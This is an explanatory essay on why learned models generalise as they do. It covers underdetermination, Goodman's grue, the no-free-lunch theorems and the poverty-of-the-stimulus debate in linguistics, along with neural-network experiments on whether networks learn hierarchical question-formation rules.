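# Inductive bias and selection as explanations of how learned models generalise

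## How the same data fit many different rules

Machine learning fits a computer model to examples so that it can handle new cases. The rule a model has learned, or its generalisation, is what it does on every possible input, including inputs it wasn't trained on. A finite set of examples never fixes this rule completely, because several rules agree on all the examples and disagree elsewhere. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A trained model still follows one of these rules, and theories of generalisation try to explain why it follows that one.

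Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, consider predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it reeks. These features give 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind can be tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Someone who has tasted five of the eight kinds hasn't tasted the other three, so 2³ = 8 functions still fit the data. With seven features there are 128 kinds of bowl. Tasting 100 of them leaves 28 untasted, and 2²⁸ functions, about 268 million, still fit the data.

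In general, if there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible answers, observing the answers for *m* inputs leaves *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions that fit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that these functions divide equally among the *k* answers at any unseen input. Its example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18. An unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people guess that it returns 0 for 0, assuming that the function returns its input. But *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, returns 9 for 0 and fits the three observations equally well, because the product is zero at exactly those points.

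The second function looks contrived, but it is hard to say why without appealing to taste. The size of the family each function belongs to does not distinguish them, even though a small family is less likely to contain a member that fits the data by luck. The first function belongs to the family of 361 straight lines, and the second belongs to an equally small family, the cubics that begin *x*³ − 4*x*² and leave the last two coefficients free.

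### Green and grue

The best-known form of this difficulty is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Suppose that every emerald examined before some future time *t* is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is then both green and grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the first hypothesis implies that the next emerald, first examined after *t*, will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. The two rules are coextensive, meaning that they give the same output on everything seen so far.

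Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time, since the same objection could be made to "green". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, he introduced a shared counterpart, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a time. Because the two vocabularies are symmetrical, no test of grammatical or logical form can show which is suitable for prediction. Goodman instead favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have made many predictions with it and none with "grue".

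That describes what people do without justifying it. Goodman acknowledged that appealing to past patterns settles little: "Regularities are where you find them and you can find them anywhere." In *Task Switching and Natural Projectibility*, Torsell (2025) recalls Patrick Suppes's reply that predicates like "grue" are no trouble for animals because animals never consider them. The reply is fair but incomplete, because an animal that never considers "grue" already favours some rules over others, and it did not get that preference from observing emeralds.

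### Why a learner needs a bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the corresponding argument about machines. A learner with no preferences keeps every function that fits its examples and labels each new input by majority vote among them. By the count above, half of these functions output yes and half output no at every unseen input, however many examples the learner has had. The learner can therefore only repeat its data. To generalise, it needs an inductive bias, a neutral term for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well.

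David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned the thought into a theorem in the 1990s. In the simplest version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald present, there is a finite set of inputs, each with a yes or no label, and a learning algorithm *A* that takes a labelled sample *S* and returns a function *A*(*S*). The sample leaves at least one input out. The theorem then assumes that every target function *f* is equally likely, which is to say that *f* follows the uniform distribution *U*. Under that assumption,

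E over *f* ~ *U* of [error of *A*(*S*) on inputs outside *S*] = 1/2,

for every algorithm *A*. This is the no-free-lunch theorem. The oatmeal shows why it holds. If the taster has tried six of the eight kinds, four targets remain possible. Whatever the algorithm predicts for the two untried bowls, one of the four targets agrees with it on both, two agree on one bowl, and one agrees on neither. The average error is one half. An algorithm that deliberately preferred the candidate with the worst record on held-out data would do no worse.

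The no-free-lunch theorem depends on the strange assumption that all targets are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, observe that this assumption makes learning impossible, since each unseen label is a coin toss whatever came before. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound on how often such targets can be compressed. If a function's labels are a string of bits drawn uniformly at random, the chance that any program at least ten bits shorter than the string could print it is at most 1 in 512, so nearly all the targets the theorem averages over have no pattern that a learner could find.

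A weaker statement holds without the assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), explains generalisation by alignment, meaning how closely a learner's preferences match the functions that actually occur. This is the useful part of the theorem, but it leaves open which preferences a given learner has. For neural networks, that depends on how people build and train them.

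### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the fixed plan by which the weights transform an input into an output. Training usually means gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss, ∇*L*, points in the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step the opposite way: new weights = old weights − *η*∇*L*, where *η* sets the size of the step. It repeats this, often millions of times. The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so two rules that give the same outputs on all of them have the same loss.

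Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. The model reads a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss at that point is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Gradient descent lowers the average loss. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the correct answer at each point is the token that comes next. In learning to predict the text, the model picks up grammar, facts and a range of styles.

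Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on new data or with a new loss. The data set is typically far smaller than the pretraining text, and developers choose it to suit a purpose, such as answering questions politely. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, as pretraining does, but it starts from the pretrained weights and therefore from whatever tendencies the model acquired in pretraining.

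In reinforcement learning, the model has no correct answer to copy. It produces an output, a person or a program gives that output a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Torsell traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose 1911 "law of effect" held that animals tend to repeat responses closely followed by satisfaction. Reward, like loss, depends on what the model did, so two rules that lead to the same outputs throughout training earn the same reward, however differently they would act elsewhere.

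### Where bias comes from

A network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, its initial weights, the training algorithm and any earlier training. The first three are in place before the network sees any data and make up its innate bias. Earlier training gives it an acquired bias.

Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tested how architecture affects which rule a network learns. They trained several kinds of network, 100 of each from different random starts, on only four examples. Each example was a string of nine letters with a one-letter answer, such as aaaabaaaa with the answer b, or aaaaaaaaa with the answer a. At least three rules fit the examples: return the middle letter, return the fifth letter, or return whichever letter is rarest. These rules can give different answers on other strings. In abaaa, the middle and fifth letters are both a,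 while the rarest is b. Among transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, 79 of the 100 followed the rarest-letter rule on every test string. Among convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, 84 followed the fifth-letter rule. An earlier study had reported that transformers prefer the middle letter, but its test strings could not distinguish the middle letter from the rarest one, so its results fit both rules.

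The initial weights also matter, because some of those transformers did not follow the majority's rule perfectly even though only their random start differed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared whole language models that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The models' predictions first converged during training and then drifted apart. The larger models later converged again, but the smaller ones never did.

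The training algorithm also favours some solutions over others. When researchers use gradient descent to fit a table of numbers as a product of several matrices, it tends to find tables with few independent rows, even though the loss contains no term that favours them. Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before training.

It matters whether a bias is innate or acquired, because the two can point in opposite directions. Wilson and Frank tried to make their transformers favour the middle-letter rule, which reflects nested structure like that of sentences. They added strings of varying length, made short strings more common than long ones, and even marked the nesting with brackets, but the transformers still favoured the rarest letter. Yet large transformers pretrained on ordinary text do learn rules that depend on nested structure. Someone who had studied only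 the pretrained models might attribute to the architecture a preference that came from the text. That mistake would invalidate any argument about what a learner brings to its data, including Chomsky's argument about children and grammar.

Acquired bias cannot fully explain generalisation either. The earlier data were also finite and fitted many rules, so something else must have determined which rule was learned. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of no free lunch for this case, showing that if every sequence of learning problems is equally likely, complete knowledge of past problems does not help with the next. They apply the same reasoning to evolution. If a population starts with all possible functions in equal numbers, it does no better than chance on each new test, however many tests its members have survived.

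In practice the two kinds of bias also overlap. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, from November 2026, describes 278 language models that differ only in the seeds for their initial weights and data order.

After fine-tuning, most of the models in *Pretraining Representation Lottery* handled new examples of the familiar kind well, with a median accuracy of 0.89, but only 15 of the 278 reached the top two tiers on unfamiliar kinds of input. Pretraining loss was little help in finding those 15, since only 2 of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss. For most models, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. A bias that seems to come from the text can therefore depend on the random starting weights or the random order of the text.

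### Equal loss, different behaviour

Developers usually judge a language model by its test loss, which is its loss on text it did not train on. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, showed that models can have almost the same test loss and follow different rules. They call such models non-identifiable, since their test loss does not distinguish them.

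Their demonstration uses a toy language defined by two rules. Each string must have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a may come after a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, but a model could still follow the first by adding bb. The standard measure of the gap between the true distribution *p* and the model's distribution *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all strings *x* of *p*(*x*) log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). Strings that begin with abaa never occur in the language, so *p*(*x*) = 0 and they add nothing to the sum. A model can therefore continue abaa in any way and still have a perfect score.

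Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on this language. With ordinary training, the models had a test loss of 0.0215 and matched the counts on 44% of the rule-breaking prompts. A second group, also trained on rule-breaking strings with mismatched counts, had a loss of 0.0223 and never matched the counts. A third group, also trained on rule-breaking strings with matching counts, had a loss of 0.0199 and matched the counts 83% of the time. Because the extra strings gave the groups different training data, the comparison is evidence about what test loss can detect, not about what one data set produces. The ordinary models are better evidence about the second question. Nothing in their data or loss favoured matching the counts after a broken prompt, and an untrained network never did so, yet individual runs matched them between 34% and 63% of the time. Reizinger and colleagues attribute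 this to inductive bias.

In real text, few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. For prompts that are possible but very rare, the same researchers prove a related result about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In an idealised setting where a perfect model of the text has this ability, another model can lack it even when its divergence from the perfect model is arbitrarily small.

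Something other than fit to the data determines which rule a model follows, and there are two broad explanations. One is that the learner starts with a bias toward some rules. The classic form of this explanation is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics. The other, a family of accounts, is that training strengthens whichever components (reusable pieces of learned behaviour inside the model) are available and persist, so a rule can win without a built-in preference for it.

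## The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

In the 1960s and 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn a language from what they hear without a prior bias toward certain grammars. The speech around a child is finite and often broken, and it fits many grammars, yet children in the same community learn nearly the same one. Around 1980 Chomsky named this reasoning "the argument from poverty of the stimulus", where the stimulus is the speech a child hears. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, treat it as the philosophical problem of induction applied to children. On their reading, the basis for generalising must come from the learner. Chomsky added that part of this basis is specific to language.

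### Two rules for asking a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by putting an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is" or "can", at the front. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child who hears many such questions could settle on either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front.
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

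Both rules give the right question for every statement that has only one auxiliary. They give different questions for "The man who is tall is happy", where the first "is" belongs to the relative clause "who is tall" and the second to the main clause. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no adult speaker accepts, while moving the main-clause auxiliary gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?"

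A speaker can apply the first-auxiliary rule by scanning the words from left to right and stopping at the first auxiliary. The main-clause rule requires the speaker to recognise "the man who is tall" as a single unit, the subject, and look past it. Linguists call this second kind of rule structure-dependent. Chomsky held that children consider only structure-dependent rules, a restriction he described as an "innate schematism applied by the mind to the data of experience". The proposal is surprising because the first-auxiliary rule looks simpler and works for the short questions that children presumably hear first.

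Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, pointed out that a child who adopted the first-auxiliary rule would have trouble unlearning it. Adults seldom correct children's grammar, and children mostly ignore the corrections they get. A child who heard "Is the man who is tall happy?" could add a second rule to allow it and keep the first. Other grammatical errors, such as "Who deaded my kitty cat?", start at about age three and continue until at least seven. So if children ever adopted the first-auxiliary rule, the resulting errors should be easy to find.

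### What children say

Crain and Nakayama looked for those errors in 30 children aged from three years two months to five years eleven months. Each child put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll, which one experimenter operated. The other experimenter showed the child a picture and gave a prompt such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The prompt contained the statement, and the child had to turn it into a question. The experimenters first used three easy sentences, such as "The girl is tall", to check that the children understood the game. They then used six test sentences, each with a relative clause inside the subject.

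Of the children's 168 questions, 67 (40%) were ungrammatical. The younger half of the group got 62% wrong and the older half 20%. In 39 of the errors the child used an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In 15 the child started a question and then began again, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" The other 13 were a mixture. No child made the error that the first-auxiliary rule predicts, as in "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"

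The extra auxiliaries cast doubt on this conclusion, because a child who put an extra "is" at the front might have copied it from the relative clause, ignoring the structure of the sentence. So Crain and Nakayama retested ten of the children who had made this error, using sentences with a different auxiliary in each clause, such as "The boy who is happy can see Mickey Mouse". Their error rate rose from 65% to 79%, but none of their errors repeated the auxiliary of the relative clause.

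If all 168 answers were independent, a count of zero errors would exclude, at the usual 95% level, a true error rate above about 1.8%, since 0.982¹⁶⁸ is roughly 0.05. Each child gave several answers, so the real limit is higher. In 2008 Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine ran similar experiments with "can" as well as "is" and found that children do occasionally move the wrong auxiliary. The claim that children never make this error was therefore too strong, though the error's rarity still needs explaining.

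The test sentences were also consistent with other rules. The psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out to Crain and Nakayama that relative clauses usually carry information the speaker takes for granted. A child who avoided moving words out of such clauses would produce the same questions as a child who followed the main-clause rule. A sentence like "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball" could distinguish the two rules, because it doesn't assume that anyone has already mentioned particular boys, but the experiment included no such sentences. The children had also been hearing English for at least three years, so whatever steered them away from the first-auxiliary rule could have been innate or learned from other sentences.

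### The argument in steps

Writers on this subject rarely state the argument the same way twice. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, collected thirteen different claims that appear in it, among them that children learn fast, that nobody rewards them for progress, and that the speech they hear is full of slips. Most of these are beside the point here. Slips of the tongue make learning harder, but a perfectly clean sample would still fit many grammars. The version that bears on generalisation has three premises and two inferences:

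1. Several rules fit the sentences a child typically hears and differ on other sentences.
2. The child's input doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between them.
3. Children reliably end up with the correct rule.
4. *First inference:* children therefore have a bias toward the correct rule.
5. *Second inference:* that bias is therefore innate and specific to language.

The first inference follows from the three premises. It applies the general need for inductive bias to one learner and one task.

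The second inference adds two claims that the premises don't mention, that the bias is innate and that it is specific to language. Pearl, in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, stresses that "prior" does not mean "innate". A child may come to complex questions with a bias that she acquired earlier from simpler sentences. And an innate bias may be general, such as a preference for short descriptions, which would apply to tunes and faces as much as to grammar. In a 1971 passage that Lasnik and Lidz quote, Chomsky himself called the innateness of grammatical principles an empirical hypothesis and allowed that they might be "special cases of more general principles of mind".

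### Which rules compete

Nobody disputes that several rules fit any finite sample, but critics dispute whether linguists have picked the right competing rules. The question example assumes that children learn an operation that moves words around and must find out how far it applies. Pullum and Scholz doubt that children learn such an operation, and they illustrate this with a different construction. English speakers reject "Who did they think that was available?", and linguists usually ask what stops children from overextending a broad rule for forming questions, but children may never form the broad rule. They might instead learn patterns one at a time, "more than was available" from one set of examples and "things that were available" from another. They would then never learn the rejected pattern, because no example of it occurs.

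Under this reply, the child still needs a bias, but a different one. A child who learns pattern by pattern is biased toward narrow rules, and that bias needs its own explanation. It also can't be too strong, or the child would only repeat sentences she had heard. The reply does show that the difficulty of the child's task depends on the linguist's theory of what she learns. Finding a movement rule among many tempting alternatives is harder than adding one small pattern to a list.

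### How rare the deciding sentences are

The second premise is the one researchers can check most directly, by counting. In 1981 Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot stated it in its strongest form, that people come to know things about their language for which their childhood experience contained no evidence. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson answered that this version is self-defeating. Suppose a linguist says that English speakers know some fact without having had evidence for it. If the linguist discovered the fact from English sentences, the evidence exists and a child could have used it too. If the linguist knows it innately, the linguist is assuming the argument's conclusion.

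Pullum and Scholz thought a weaker form of the argument would survive this attack. In this form, the evidence exists, and a linguist could find it by searching enough text, but it is so rare that an ordinary child might never encounter it. They then examined four published cases, two of them very famous, and concluded that none held up. They objected to a style of argument in which linguists treated a research programme as if somebody had already carried it out. They did not deny nativism, the view that infants have some innate knowledge specific to language, and they left open whether a general-purpose learner could learn a language from a child's input. Sampson (2002), in *Exploring the richness of the stimulus*, agreed with nearly all of this and added that, as far as the evidence goes, people's languages simply reflect the samples they heard.

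Nativists such as Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, accepted that deciding sentences exist but replied that there are too few of them. A raw count can't show this by itself, because nobody knows in advance how many examples a child needs. Legate and Yang therefore compared the frequency of the evidence for this rule with what children need in order to learn other parts of grammar, and judged the evidence insufficient by that standard.

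The estimates vary widely. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites Legate and Yang for a figure below 0.1% of sentences in speech to children, and reports 0.22% from its own count. Brian MacWhinney, who built the main archive of recorded speech to children, searched about three million utterances and found one example. A child who has heard two million sentences would have heard 4,400 examples at the 0.22% rate and probably none at MacWhinney's. A gap that wide suggests that the researchers counted different constructions. Questions with exactly the same form as "Is the man who is tall happy?" are very rare, but loosely similar ones are less rare.

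Even an agreed figure would not show whether a learner hears enough evidence, because that depends on how the learner uses it. A learner that abandons a rule after one clear counterexample needs to hear only one, while a cautious learner, which treats odd sentences as possible slips, may need hundreds. The way a learner uses evidence is part of the bias the argument is meant to establish.

Nativists also cite restrictions for which children seem to hear little or no direct evidence. English speakers shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", when the question is which person should do the laughing. Yang and colleagues count no direct evidence for this restriction, since no ordinary sentence shows that the second form is wrong, yet children share adult judgements by about the age of four. Reflexive pronouns are also restricted, so that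 "herself" in "My mother said the girl likes herself" can refer to the girl but not to the speaker's mother. Yang and colleagues found deciding evidence for this restriction in 0.067% of sentences. Pullum and Scholz would treat the "wanna" case as a separate problem, because it concerns how children learn what is forbidden when nobody tells them, and they think piecemeal learning can explain it. If they are wrong, nativists can make their argument without relying on yes/no questions.

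### Learning from indirect evidence

A child might choose the right rule without hearing a sentence that decides the matter, because other sentences can provide indirect evidence, which bears on the choice only after some inference. The absence of a form can also be evidence. Pearl describes a child choosing between two accounts of where English puts question words. On the strict account, question words always go to the front, as in "What did this penguin do?" On the loose account, they may also stay in place, as in "This penguin did what?" Every sentence that fits the strict account also fits the loose one, so no sentence can refute the loose account.

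Probability can still separate the two accounts. Pearl's example has six sentence forms, three with "what" at the front of its clause and three with "what" left in place. Suppose each account makes all the forms it permits equally likely. Each form with "what" at the front then has a probability of 1/3 on the strict account, which permits only those three, and 1/6 on the loose one, which permits all six. Every such question a learner hears therefore doubles the odds in favour of the strict account, and ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This is known as the size principle, and it isn't specific to language. It does require a learner that considers both accounts and expects speakers to use the forms available to them.

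The size principle alone doesn't help with "The man who is tall is happy", because neither question rule is a looser version of the other and both predict the simple questions equally well. The indirect evidence has to come from other kinds of sentence. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen looked for it in the crudest place, the frequency with which one word follows another. Their model estimated from speech to children how likely each word is after the word before it, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole sentence. For the running example, most of the word pairs are the same in both versions and cancel out. The correct question beats the incorrect one if this ratio is greater than 1:

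[P(is | who) × P(tall | is) × P(happy | tall)] / [P(tall | who) × P(is | tall) × P(happy | is)].

Here P(is | who) is the probability that "is" follows "who". Speech to children often contains "who is" and almost never "who tall", and this difference can outweigh those between the other word pairs. The model gave the higher score to the correct question in most of the test pairs, although it did not represent clauses or subjects.

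Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed in 2008 that the success was largely an accident of English. "Who is" is common because adults ask things like "Who is that?", where "who" is a question word and introduces no relative clause. The model did not distinguish the two uses of "who", so these questions helped it choose the correct sentences with relative clauses. The advantage disappears in "Is the ball that the girl is sitting on big?", because neither the correct nor the incorrect version contains "that is". The model did badly on sentences of this and other kinds. Yang and colleagues describe the success of the early statistical learners as superficial and say it did not carry over to other sentence types. Kam's result removes one proposed source of indirect evidence, but leaves open whether a learner that represents phrases could find better evidence in the same speech.

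Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier studied a learner of that sort in 2011. It weighs whole grammars against each other by Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of a grammar *G* given the data *D* satisfies

P(*G* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *G*) × P(*G*).

The first factor is higher for a grammar that makes the observed sentences likely, so a grammar that also permits endless unheard sentences scores lower. The second factor, the prior, is higher for short grammars. Some candidates were flat, treating sentences as strings of word categories, and others were hierarchical, building sentences from phrases nested inside phrases. The data were sentences that adults had spoken to one child, with each word replaced by its category.

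The hierarchical grammar did best on the full set of sentences. It is shorter than a flat grammar because it defines a noun phrase once and reuses the definition everywhere, while a flat grammar has to describe the same sequence separately for each position. A learner that hears "I see the man who is tall" can infer that "the man who is tall" can go wherever "the man" can. Since "Is the man happy?" is a sentence, the learner can then form "Is the man who is tall happy?" without having heard an example. The evidence for choosing between the grammars is spread over thousands of ordinary sentences that contain no complex question. On the smallest samples, which had only the most frequent sentence types, simpler grammars did better, so the preference for hierarchy came from the data together with a general preference for short descriptions.

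The usual objection is that Perfors and colleagues supplied both kinds of grammar. Their learner chose a hierarchical grammar but did not invent it, and a nativist can say that the ability to represent hierarchy is exactly the innate endowment in question. This is a fair point, but a nativist who makes it concedes that a learner able to represent hierarchy needs no built-in preference for it. To complete the argument, the nativist would have to show that this ability is specific to language, when people also seem to use nested structure in planning actions and following music. A more fundamental objection is that the learner only judged which strings of categories are good sentences and never related a statement to its question. A child who knows that "the man who is tall" is a phrase could still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. To rule that out, the learner must prefer rules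 that use the phrases it has found, and the experiment did not test for such a preference.

### How much each version proves

In *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, Ramsey and Stich (1990) distinguished three versions of the argument, each stronger than the last. They were responding to early claims that neural networks had refuted Chomsky, and they thought both sides had conflated the versions.

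The conclusion of the weakest version is only that children have an innate learning mechanism with a strong bias toward some grammars. Ramsey and Stich call this minimal nativism. A video recorder or a puppy exposed to the same speech doesn't acquire a grammar, so children must have something that recorders and puppies lack. Almost nobody denies this. Even the empiricist philosopher W. V. Quine granted that an empiricist is "up to his neck in innate mechanisms of learning readiness". No discovery about neural networks could refute minimal nativism, because a network that learned English perfectly would have a bias too.

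The next version, anti-empiricism, is the claim that the bias is not one an empiricist could accept. To argue for it, Chomsky imagined a competent scientist who receives the same speech as the child and may use any method of good science, including a preference for simple theories. She may not learn the language in the ordinary way, since she would then have a speaker's intuitions as extra data. She can think of the right grammar, but also of many wrong ones. If she can't pick out the right one by these methods, then a child who does must have something beyond them.

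For this to work, the two grammars must be about equally simple, agree on the sentences children usually hear, and disagree elsewhere. Hornstein and Lightfoot offered an example. In "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max", "the one" can mean "the story" or "the funny story". One of two comparably simple grammars allows only the first reading, and some children probably never hear anything that rules that grammar out. Ramsey and Stich thought that many such cases, if they survived scrutiny, would make a strong argument against empiricism.

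Which question rule is simpler depends on what the scientist measures. Taken alone, "move the first auxiliary" is simpler than "move the main-clause auxiliary", so a scientist who preferred simple rules would choose wrongly, which would support Chomsky's argument even more than a tie. But Perfors and colleagues measured the simplicity of whole grammars, and by that measure hierarchical structure is simpler. Their learner used only fit and brevity, the same criteria the scientist may use. If the result extends from describing sentences to forming questions, this example no longer counts against empiricism.

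In the strongest version, which Ramsey and Stich call rationalism, the child's bias consists of information about language in particular. If all human languages share certain features and the scientist knows them at the start, she can ignore every grammar that lacks them, which makes her search manageable. By analogy, the child has this information too, and the speech the child hears works mainly as a trigger. This is an inference to the best explanation, which Chomsky defended as the only substantive proposal available, so it weakens as soon as somebody produces a rival that works. Yang and colleagues' version has the same weakness, because it concludes that learners *must* have biases specific to language partly because it is "not obvious" how a general-purpose learner could find the right rule.

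So the argument does show that any learner that reliably goes beyond its data in the same direction has a bias. To conclude that children have an innate bias for language, a nativist needs at least two more premises: that children did not acquire the bias from other things they had heard, and that no general preference would have led them to the same rule. Experiments on children can hardly test either premise, because nobody can raise a child on a controlled sample of English. Researchers can, however, choose both the starting bias of an artificial neural network and every sentence of its input.

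## Tests of the argument on neural networks

Researchers test the argument by training a neural network on sentences that fit both question rules, then giving it sentences on which the rules differ. They call the first-auxiliary rule linear, because it depends only on word order, and the main-clause rule hierarchical, because it depends on how phrases nest. The training sentences don't distinguish the rules, so the network's choice on the new sentences reflects its inductive bias. If a network with no built-in grammar follows the hierarchical rule, a learner can reach that rule without a bias specific to language. A network that follows the linear rule shows only that its own bias differs from a child's.

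### Small networks and invented English

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, generated their training sentences from a fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence told the network either to repeat it or to turn it into a question. The network repeated sentences of every kind, including those with a relative clause in the subject, such as "my walrus that will eat can giggle", but it never saw those turned into questions during training. Without the repetition task, it might have learned that subjects cannot contain relative clauses. After training, the researchers had the network form the missing questions and looked at the first word. For the walrus sentence, "can" indicates that the network used the hierarchical rule, and "will" indicates the linear rule.

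The networks were recurrent, which means they read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. The researchers compared simple recurrent networks with two more elaborate designs, GRUs and LSTMs. They built each of the three kinds with and without attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at earlier points in the sentence. They trained each of the six resulting designs on two versions of the invented language, with 100 random starts per version, for a total of 1,200 networks.

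Only the GRUs with attention showed a strong preference for the main auxiliary. GRUs without attention chose the first auxiliary nearly every time, and so did most LSTMs, although one LSTM with attention chose the main auxiliary almost every time. All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often in the version of the language where auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"). Agreement is a clue to structure because a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer.

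The networks did worse on complete questions than on first words. The GRUs with attention fronted the main auxiliary and deleted it from its old position, as English requires, in only 3% of their outputs. In 21% they fronted it and deleted nothing, which is also a common error among children. In another 24% they fronted the main auxiliary but deleted the first one, turning "his newt who can giggle could swim" into "could his newt who giggle could swim". Crain and Nakayama never saw a child make this error. The networks had learned which auxiliary goes to the front, but it is doubtful that they had learned the hierarchical rule.

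The same researchers looked for the source of the preference in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). They trained more than 3,500 networks and found that features unrelated to grammar could change which rule a network learned. A GRU keeps the values in its internal state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has a part whose values can grow without limit, which makes counting easier and may therefore favour rules based on position. When the researchers imposed the limit on LSTMs with one type of attention, the median share of questions that began with the main auxiliary rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the matching GRUs lowered their share from 78% to 54%. Results also varied by chance, with simple recurrent networks that differed only in their random seed ranging from 17% to 90%.

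A second task showed that even the successful networks had no general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put past-tense sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with the subject, "zebra", and gives "swims", while the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and gives "swim". Every network that processed sentences word by word followed the linear rule, with a median accuracy of at most 5%.

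Only one design passed both tests. It combined words into phrases according to a parse, a tree diagram of the sentence's structure, and scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. The tree structure did not guarantee this result, because the same design learned the linear rule perfectly when its training questions supported that rule. However, the researchers had supplied the correct parse of every sentence. With incorrect trees the scores fell to 5% and 7%, and a network designed to form its own trees scored 5% on both tasks. A child has to work out the parse, so the experiment does not show that a built-in expectation of tree structure would be enough.

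### Learning from speech to children

Real speech might contain clues to hierarchy that an invented language lacks. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, tested this with 9.6 million words that other people said in transcribed conversations with North American children. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 90% of this text to predict the next word. The networks learned the text's general patterns well enough to predict held-out speech better than a strong model based on five-word sequences.

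The researchers then gave the networks six versions of each test question. Each version had either the first or the main auxiliary at the front, with the first auxiliary, the main one or neither deleted from its original position. The networks chose only one version less often than the correct one. The LSTMs chose the two versions that depend only on hierarchy (the correct one, and the one that fronts the main auxiliary but deletes nothing) 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

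In a second experiment, networks turned statements into questions after training on 10,870 real examples. They almost always produced the right first word for ordinary sentences, but when the linear and hierarchical rules gave different answers, they followed the linear rule more often. Sometimes they followed neither. For certain pairs of auxiliaries, they usually put the same word first wherever it stood in the sentence, a third rule that is usually left out of the debate. Training first on the whole collection of speech helped the LSTMs a little and made the transformers worse, so exposure to many other kinds of sentence was not enough for them to learn the hierarchical rule.

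Yedetore and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the language children hear doesn't guarantee human-like generalisation. They think it more likely that learners need a hierarchical bias, but they accept that some other general-purpose learner might succeed without one. Their networks also received less information than children do, because text leaves out intonation, gestures and the scene being described.

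In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) gave networks one of the missing sources of information, vision. A picture of a cat with glasses shows that the cat is walking, which could help a learner see that "walks" agrees with "cat". They trained captioning networks on sentences that mostly fit both the hierarchical agreement rule and the linear one, giving some networks the matching images and others only visual noise. With simple drawings of coloured shapes, the images helped the networks adopt the hierarchical rule sooner. With about 349,000 captioned photographs, the images made no substantial difference. Vision may therefore help a child who already knows which part of a scene a sentence describes, but ordinary photographs did not substantially help a network that had to learn this.

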